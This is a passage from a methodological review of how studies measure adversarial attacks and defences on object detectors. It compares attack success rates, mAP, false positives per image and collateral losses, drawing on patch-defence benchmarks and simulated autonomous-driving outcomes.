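
| Detector | Limit | Fall in boxes | Fall in AP50 | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
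| EMS-YOLO | 2/255 | 75.4% | 59.1% | −16.3 |
| EMS-YOLO | 4/255 | 72.2% | 81.0% | +8.8 |
| EMS-YOLO | 8/255 | 29.0% | 92.0% | +63.0 |
| SpikeYOLO | 8/255 | 85.6% | 91.1% | +5.5 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 8/255 | 99.6% | 95.9% | −3.7 |

The effect appeared in only one of the four spiking detectors, EMS-YOLO, and faded as the optimisation became stronger. EMS-YOLO's index fell to 5.6 with 100 steps of PGD and to 0.4 with APGD, a version that adapts its step size. Under APGD the detector lost 89.0% of its boxes. Kang and Baek suggest that the restrictions that make EMS-YOLO suitable for spiking chips may be the cause, but acknowledge that a single model is not enough to establish this. The study is good evidence that accuracy can collapse while most of the box count survives, but only weak evidence of how often that happens.

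Kang and Baek use different confidence thresholds for the two halves of the index, counting boxes at 0.25 but calculating AP from boxes down to 0.001. If an attack lowered every confidence below 0.25 without changing the order, the number of boxes would fall by 100% and AP would hardly change, so the index would be close to −100. A negative value can therefore mean that the detector still outputs the boxes, but at low confidence. The box count is also a net figure, so it doesn't change if a detector loses ten correct boxes and gains ten false ones.

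### A count of boxes is not a success rate

Kang and Baek's result shows that counting boxes without checking them is unreliable, but it does not show that mAP is better than per-object success rates.

A success rate computed by matching boxes to ground truth would have shown the collapse. In the example image, the number of boxes falls by 0%, but the detector loses 100% of the objects it had found.

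The published figures support the same conclusion for the whole test, though Kang and Baek do not report a matched success rate. A class's AP is at least about precision × recall at any one threshold, because the adjusted precision is at least as high at every lower recall level. Suppose a class has an AP50 of 0.042 under attack and the detector reports as many boxes of that class as there are objects. Precision and recall are then equal, and neither can be much above 20%, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the detector found 60% of the objects before the attack, it must have lost at least about two thirds of the ones it had found.

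A per-object success rate can be the same whether the detector reports nothing or reports many misplaced boxes, but these two outputs may affect the rest of the system quite differently.

### No box, a box on the patch, or a box elsewhere

Liang and colleagues divide failures along these lines in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. They tested images of one person wearing a patch, and sorted each failure into one of three kinds:

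- omission, when the model returns no valid box
- substitution, when it returns a box that has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the patch
- displacement, when it returns a box that matches neither the person nor the patch.

The three shares add up to the conditional success rate, which counts only people whom the model detects when the patch is plain grey. The table gives the shares as percentages for a conventional detector, an open-vocabulary detector and a vision-language model. Small discrepancies in the totals come from rounding.

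| Model | Images | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 331 photographs | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 78.3 |
| YOLO11s | Waymo | 81.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 | 86.1 |
| GDINO-Tiny | 331 photographs | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 63.6 |
| GDINO-Tiny | Waymo | 8.8 | 16.6 | 36.7 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 331 photographs | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Waymo | 0.0 | 0.9 | 38.8 | 39.7 |

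When YOLO11s fails, it usually returns no box, while Qwen3-VL-2B always returns one. Liang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to the form of the output. A detector drops any box whose confidence is too low, so an attack can remove a box by lowering its confidence. Qwen3-VL-2B writes the coordinates as ordinary text whether or not it has located the person, so the same kind of attack can only move the box.

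A single success rate doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure. GDINO-Tiny's total success rate is nearly the same on both sets of images, but most failures on the first set produce no box, while most failures on the Waymo street scenes produce a box in the wrong place.

Liang and colleagues consider misplaced boxes potentially more dangerous than missing ones, partly because they treat a missing box as a visible failure. This holds when the software has evidence that a person should be there. A tracker that has followed a pedestrian for several frames can carry the estimated position forward when the box disappears. But if the pedestrian has just stepped out from behind a van, the detector's output is the same as it would be for an empty road.

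A box on the patch makes the person seem farther away. It also moves with the person, so a tracker may treat it as the same object. A box elsewhere can make a car brake unnecessarily while the car fails to react to the real pedestrian.

However, "elsewhere" includes both a box on a distant lamp post and a loose box that has an IoU of 0.45 with the person, which a car might still respond to correctly. Recording the overlap with the target would separate these cases. In a scene with several people, the evaluator would also have to match the other people's boxes first. Otherwise, they would count an omission as a displacement whenever a neighbour had a correct box.

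### False positives per image

The simplest companion to a success rate is the number of false positives per image at the operating point. *Defect-Intent Ambiguity Addressing for Training-Free Deterministic PCB Defect Localization*, a study of circuit-board inspection, defines it in essentially this way for a confidence threshold t:

false positives per image = false boxes with confidence of at least t / number of images

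In the example with 20 cars, the number of false boxes per image is 3 for both attacks that add them, whether the boxes have a confidence of 0.99 or 0.60, so this measure shows the case that AP misses. The count on clean images is needed for comparison, because if a detector already reports two false boxes per image, a rise to three means the attack added only one.

An average can hide how false boxes are spread across images. Over 100 images, an attack that adds three false boxes to each image and one that adds 300 to a single image both average 3 per image, but the first affects every image and the second only one. The share of images with at least one new false box distinguishes the two attacks.

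The location of false boxes also matters. Cao and colleagues regard the fragmentary boxes that a patch often leaves around a pedestrian as harmless, since the car would still brake, but each one counts as a false positive if it fails the matching rule. An evaluator can address this by counting boxes that overlap a real object, which are poorly localised or duplicates, separately from boxes on empty background, where the detector has reported an object that isn't there.

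Separate success rates are also useful for attacks with several possible aims. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) gives separate scores for removed, changed and added predictions, so success at adding boxes does not count as success at hiding objects.

### Losses among unattacked objects

Collateral damage needs its own rate, calculated over objects that the attacker neither targeted nor altered:

loss rate of unattacked objects = unattacked objects found before the attack and not after it / unattacked objects found before the attack

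In the example with 20 cars, this rate is 50% for the attack that also hides five other cars and 0% for the other attacks. A low rate supports a claim that an attack is selective. If the rate is as high as the success rate on the targets, the attack may just be degrading the whole image.

*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* reports something close to this measure. The attacker transmits a radio signal meant to hide one type of drone while leaving others detectable, and the paper gives miss rates for both groups with and without the attack. The table shows three of its physical tests.

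| Detector and distance | Target: clean | Target: attacked | Others: clean | Others: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8, 3 m | 1.0% | 100% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| YOLOv11, 5 m | 1.7% | 100% | 3.9% | 16.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, 3 m | 3.9% | 90.3% | 14.7% | 6.9% |

The first two attacks were equally successful against the target, but the miss rate for the other drones hardly changed in the first test and rose about fourfold in the second. Detection of the other drones improved in the third test. The clean and attacked recordings came from separate transmissions, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between recordings. Digital tests avoid this problem because the evaluator can apply the attack to the same image and follow each object.

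Both companion measures use the boxes already saved for the success rate, so they need no further runs of the detector, but they require ground truth for the whole scene. If annotators labelled only the targets, a correct box on an unlabelled car counts as a false positive, and nobody can calculate how many other objects the attack hid.

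## Choosing and reporting measures for a study

Researchers who leave the choice of measure until last often report mAP, because the evaluation software prints it. It is safer to start from the claim:

1. Write the claim as one sentence that names the detector, the objects, the intended error and the conditions.
2. Work out what the sentence counts. "The patch hides pedestrians from YOLO26s" counts pedestrians, while "the attack makes YOLO26s unreliable on street scenes" concerns everything the detector reports.
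3. Choose a main measure that counts the same thing.
4. Add a companion measure that would expose the likeliest way for the main one to mislead.
5. Fix the thresholds, targets and controls before running the attack.

If the data cannot support the measure, the claim has to become narrower. The table applies these steps to eight common claims.

| Claim | Main measure | Companion | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
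| An attack hides one chosen object | share of eligible targets lost | loss rate of unattacked objects | mAP dilutes a single loss, and an attack that ruins the whole image also hides the target |
| An attack changes an object's label | share of eligible targets with the wrong label and without the correct one | share that lost the correct label in any way | both labels can end up on one object |
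| A patch works on a whole class | AP of that class, compared with a plain patch | share of the class lost at the operating point | other classes dilute mAP, and AP counts boxes that a deployed detector discards |
| An untargeted attack degrades the detector | clean and attacked mAP | miss rate and false positives per image | mAP covers most kinds of error but does not separate them |
| An attack fabricates objects | rise in false positives per image | share of images with a new false box | AP can miss low-ranked false boxes, and a few images can produce a high average |
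| A hidden backdoor responds to a trigger | success rate on objects with the trigger | clean mAP, beside that of an untampered detector | poor accuracy without the trigger would expose the backdoor |
| A defence protects a detector | success rate of attackers who know the defence | AP of the attacked class, clean and attacked | a defence can add false boxes or damage normal detection |
| A detector withstands bad weather | retained share of clean mAP | miss rate at a frozen operating point | weather can lower confidences without changing their order |

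Surveys give similar but incomplete advice. Nguyen and colleagues treat a higher miss rate as evidence of vanishing, a higher false positive rate as evidence of fabrication, and either as evidence of mislabelling. Their false positive rate requires a count of true negatives, so false positives per image is the practical substitute. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) list the drop in mAP, the fall in correct detections, the rise in false ones and the share of objects that disappear. They expect successful attacks to worsen several of these at once, but a precise vanishing attack can succeed without adding false boxes.

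Using mAP for every claim can leave some claims untested. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues describe an attack with general, vanishing and fabrication versions in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*. They define success object by object, but they score all three versions by mAP and call the drops success rates. On the detector AlignDETR, mAP was 51.4 without an attack, 18.1 under the general version, 1.6 under vanishing and 1.4 under fabrication. The drop under the general version is suitable evidence for a general attack. The other two drops show that the output became nearly useless, but not whether the detector reported too few boxes or too many.

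In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) show how to combine AP with a control when a patch targets a whole class. They put patches on about half the people in COCO's validation images and measured AP for people alone. YOLOv10b scored 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with plain grey patches. They measured each adversarial patch by how far AP fell below the grey-patch score, which excluded the 0.07 lost by covering people. Because about half the people wore no patch, even a perfect patch would have left a substantial AP, so a paper that uses this design should state the share of objects with patches.

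Backdoor attacks need a separate control that tests an untampered detector on objects carrying the trigger. If that detector also misses 10% of the objects, those misses cannot be attributed to the backdoor.

### A benchmark of patch defences

Zheng and colleagues built the largest of these comparisons for defences. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, and applied them to photographs from COCO and INRIA, a dataset of people, to produce 94,000 images. They tested 11 defences, of which nine are designed to find or neutralise the patch and two provide mathematical guarantees when the size and number of patches are restricted.

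Their core measures are attack success rate and AP for people at an IoU threshold of 0.5. They also measured processing time and how accurately each defence located the patch. The table shows five of the nine defences without guarantees, under attacks that hide people.

| Defence | Mean AP for people | Lowest AP for people |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
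| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The top three defences have nearly the same mean score, but their lowest scores differ more. NutNet's lowest score was almost 15 points higher than PAD's. PAD also needs about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. NutNet did lower mean AP on YOLOv7, however, from 65.1 without a defence to 63.7.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected people better, so location accuracy was a poor guide to protection. The table compares three defences against two attacks. Location accuracy is the number of pixels in both the defence's mask and the real patch, divided by the number in at least one of them, with each count summed over all images.

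| Attack | Defence | Location accuracy | AP for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | NAPGuard | 77.2 | 79.2 |
| T-SEA | PAD | 23.9 | 73.6 |
| T-SEA | NutNet | 18.1 | 68.0 |
| DM-NAP | NAPGuard | 35.0 | 74.0 |
| DM-NAP | PAD | 18.6 | 84.6 |
| DM-NAP | NutNet | 13.0 | 81.3 |

Against T-SEA, the defence that located patches best also protected people best, but against DM-NAP, whose patches look like natural images, it protected them worst. This mismatch arises partly because PAD often blacks out a lot of background along with the patch, which lowers its location accuracy but still removes the pattern. Blacking out too much can also do harm. In 540 frames with printed patches, several other defences overtook PAD because it sometimes mistook people for patches.

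The ranking may not hold on other images. Cao and colleagues tested PAD against their own patch, using their image-level success rate, PASR. On INRIA, PAD lowered this rate from 23.3% to 18.0%. On KITTI, a driving dataset where people look smaller, it raised the rate from 38.4% to 50.7%.

The main ranking also does not apply to attackers who design a patch around the defence. When Zheng and colleagues tried such attacks, PAD stayed relatively robust, while SAC, another defence that masks patches, failed easily. NutNet was more vulnerable than DIFFender, even though DIFFender had one of the lowest mean APs in the main test.

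### Confidence and AP in ARMOR

*ARMOR*, from August 2026, reports both AP and the mean confidence over all annotated cars. Its defence trains a detector for aerial images first in the ordinary way, then on images with everything except the cars blacked out, and finally on a mix of those and the original images. It puts random patches on the cars throughout.

The ablation adds these parts one at a time and shows why the pair is useful. In each row below, the attacker made a patch with knowledge of that row's detector.

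| Training | Mean confidence: clean | Mean confidence: attacked | AP: clean | AP: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary, with simulated weather | 0.96 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| ARMOR without the final phase | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| full ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The first detector seems almost unharmed when measured by AP alone, but with a mean confidence of 0.14, at most 28% of the cars can have a confidence of 0.50 or more, the usual threshold in this study. A larger share would push the mean above 0.14 even if every other car had a confidence of zero. The second detector's confidence in the cars remained high, but its AP fell sharply because it had learned to treat anything that wasn't black as a possible car and so produced false boxes.

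Full ARMOR does well on both measures, but neither gives the share of cars that the detector would still report. With a mean of 0.62, at least 24% of the cars must reach 0.50, and the real share is probably much higher. A miss rate at 0.50 would have measured this directly.

The evidence is also narrow. The main test used 63 images from the end of one video, taken by a fixed camera. Mean confidence ranged from 0.48 to 0.66 across versions of the attack, and the most damaging version started from a random patch instead of one that had worked on an undefended detector. A low success rate is weak evidence that a defence works unless several versions of the attack have been tried against it.

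### Weather and image corruption

Studies of fog, blur or sensor noise often report how much of its clean mAP a detector keeps:

retained share = average mAP over the corrupted versions / clean mAP

Dividing corrupted mAP by clean mAP separates resistance to corruption from general accuracy, but it can favour a weak detector. If one detector's mAP falls from 50 to 30 and another's from 40 to 28, the second retains 70% of its clean mAP and the first only 60%, but the first is still more accurate on the corrupted images. A paper should therefore give both mAPs as well as the ratio.

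Nguyen and colleagues describe an alternative, effective robustness, which comes from work on image classifiers. Researchers plot attacked performance against clean performance for many models and fit a curve. A model's effective robustness is its vertical distance above or below that curve. If detectors with a clean mAP of 50 usually score 32 in fog, one that scores 30 has an effective robustness of −2. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest reporting the worst case beside the mean, because the mean can hide a severe failure. A detector that keeps 95% of its mAP in rain and 95% in snow but only 20% in fog still averages 70%.

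None of these figures measures how many objects the deployed detector misses, since fog can push confidences below the detector's threshold while hardly changing mAP. A study should therefore report a miss rate alongside the retained share, using a fixed confidence threshold like the one in Vinaykumar and Kamasani's drone tests.

Mean confidence is not a substitute for a count of missed objects. In *ARMOR*'s weather test without patches, the undefended detector's mean confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.63, but the paper does not report how many cars the detector missed.

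### From missed boxes to dangerous driving

A car's tracker usually drops an object only after the detector misses it for a set number of frames in a row. Suppose that number is six. If the detector misses the object in each frame with a probability of 60%, independently of the other frames, the chance of missing it in six given frames in a row is 0.6⁶, or 5%. If the probability per frame is 90%, that chance is 53%. Timing matters too, because a miss at 40 metres may leave plenty of time to brake, while a miss at two metres may come too late to change anything.

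Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested this with stop signs. They filmed printed signs with and without attack patterns at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found them. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and brakes, randomly deleting detections to match the measured rates.

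The strongest existing attack succeeded in 71.2% of frames overall. Yet no existing attack made the car run a stop sign at speeds where it normally stopped for an unaltered sign. The attacks worked mostly at long range, and the tracker had picked up the sign before the car reached its braking distance. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patches for the distances that affect the braking decision. The results below are for one attack on YOLOv2 at 25 miles per hour.

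| Patch | Success at all distances | Success at the critical distances | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0 of 10 |
| redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 10 of 10 |

The overall success rate rose by only 17 points, but the car went from always stopping to never stopping. The success rate averaged over all distances therefore predicted the outcome poorly.

These results do not show that older attacks are harmless. Zero failures in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 28%. The simulator deleted detections at random, whereas real misses often last for many consecutive frames, which are harder for a tracker to fill in. In the same simulator, an existing pattern printed on a T-shirt led to collisions with pedestrians in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds.

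Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested attacks on the sign-recognition systems of four commercial car models. The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, and the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The attackers had no knowledge of the systems, which explains some of the gap, but the cars also tended to keep a detected sign in memory until they had passed it.

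If a car remembers each sign it detects, a hiding attack has to succeed every time the car could detect the sign. With 20 independent opportunities for detection and a 90% probability of success at each, the attack keeps the sign hidden only 12% of the time. A fake sign has to fool the detector only once, so with a 10% probability at each of 20 opportunities, it succeeds in 88% of approaches.

A small error in position can matter more than a missed frame. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) studies an attacker who sends false data to cars that share what they detect, and limits the false shift in position to half a metre. In simulation, the attack made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside it. The victim car braked late in four of ten cases, with the time to collision falling from 2.6 seconds to under 1.5. A car 1.8 metres wide, shifted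 sideways by half a metre, still has an IoU of 0.57 with its true position when seen from above, so a success rate with a threshold of 0.5 would record no loss.

Two studies of driving planners, which turn camera images directly into a path, show that other indirect measures can also fail. In one, *Off the Rails* (2026), an optimised patch had a 100% success rate on all four planners tested. A random texture also had a 100% success rate on one planner but left collision rates unchanged. The optimised patch doubled the collision rate of two planners, from 16.7% to 33.3%, though these results come from a single recorded drive.

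*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares replayed recordings with closed-loop simulation, in which the car's actions affect what it sees next. Retraining the planner DiffusionDrive on one set of scenes gave it its lowest collision rate on adversarial replays, but in closed-loop simulation it crashed in 38.8% of runs, slightly more than the 37.5% before retraining.

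The best evidence of harm is the share of closed-loop runs that end in a collision or a traffic violation, with and without the attack. Researchers who have only a detector and a video can report the longest run of missed frames and the distance at which it occurred. In Cao and colleagues' driving test, the recording began 20 metres away and lasted about ten seconds, but the longest undetected stretch was 2.30 seconds, so the detector must have reported the person at some earlier point, when a car that braked could have stopped in time.

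### A worked report

Suppose a study claims that a digital patch hides its wearer from one detector. The researchers randomly pick one annotated person from each of 600 COCO photographs. They choose an operating point of 0.35 on separate clean images and require an IoU of 0.5. The table gives each result and the sentence it supports.

| Result | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| clean mAP: 41.0, compared with 41.4 on the full validation set | "The detector worked normally on these images." |
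| eligible people: 500 of 600 | "Our success rate describes people whom the detector found without a patch." |
| lost with the patch: 310 of 500, or 62% (95% interval 58% to 66%) | "The patch hid about 62% of these people at our thresholds." |
| lost with a plain grey patch: 40 of 500, or 8% | "Covering part of the body explains only a small part of the effect." |
| other objects lost: 108 of 3,600, or 3% | "The attack mainly affected the person wearing the patch." |
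| false positives per image: 0.8 clean, 0.9 attacked | "The patch added about one false box for every ten images." |
| attacked mAP: 39.7 | "Accuracy over the whole dataset changed little." |

The small fall in mAP is consistent with the success rate. If AP for people fell by 10.5 points and the images contain 70 classes, that loss would lower mAP by only 0.15 points. Most of the 1.3-point fall would come from the slight losses in other classes.

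The threshold grid gives the success rate at nine settings, with the eligible people reselected for each. The main result uses a confidence threshold of 0.35 and an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Overlap required | Confidence 0.25 | Confidence 0.35 | Confidence 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | 41% | 54% | 63% |
| IoU of at least 0.3 | 45% | 58% | 67% |
| IoU of at least 0.5 | 49% | 62% | 71% |
| false positives per clean image | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

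The results support the conclusion that the patch works mainly by lowering confidence or removing boxes, and less by moving them. The patch hides 54% of people even when any overlapping box that belongs to the person counts as a detection. Lowering the confidence threshold to 0.25 would reduce the main success rate to 49%, but would add an average of 0.5 false boxes per clean image.

These numbers don't show that the patch hides people from object detectors in general, because the study tested only one detector. They also don't show that the patch works on the street, because nobody printed it. Claiming that the patch would make a car hit a pedestrian would require a test that includes a tracker and brakes.

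### Signs that a measure does not support the claim

Several warning signs are visible without rerunning a study:

- The paper claims to hide particular objects but reports only mAP over many classes.
- It reports an "attack success rate" without a formula, or the formula turns out to be a relative fall in mAP.
- It does not state the operating point, or it chose a new one after seeing the attacked images.
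- The success rate has no count of eligible objects, so ordinary misses may be among the successes.
- A patch covers part of the object, and there is no plain patch for comparison.
- A mislabelling study counts wrong labels without checking whether the correct ones remain.
- A fall in the number of boxes stands in for lost objects, with no matching to ground truth.
- A defence faced only attacks that took no account of it, or the paper omits its effect on clean images.
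- Thousands of video frames show the same few objects, and the confidence interval treats each frame as independent.
- The conclusion mentions crashes, but the experiment stopped at the detector's output.
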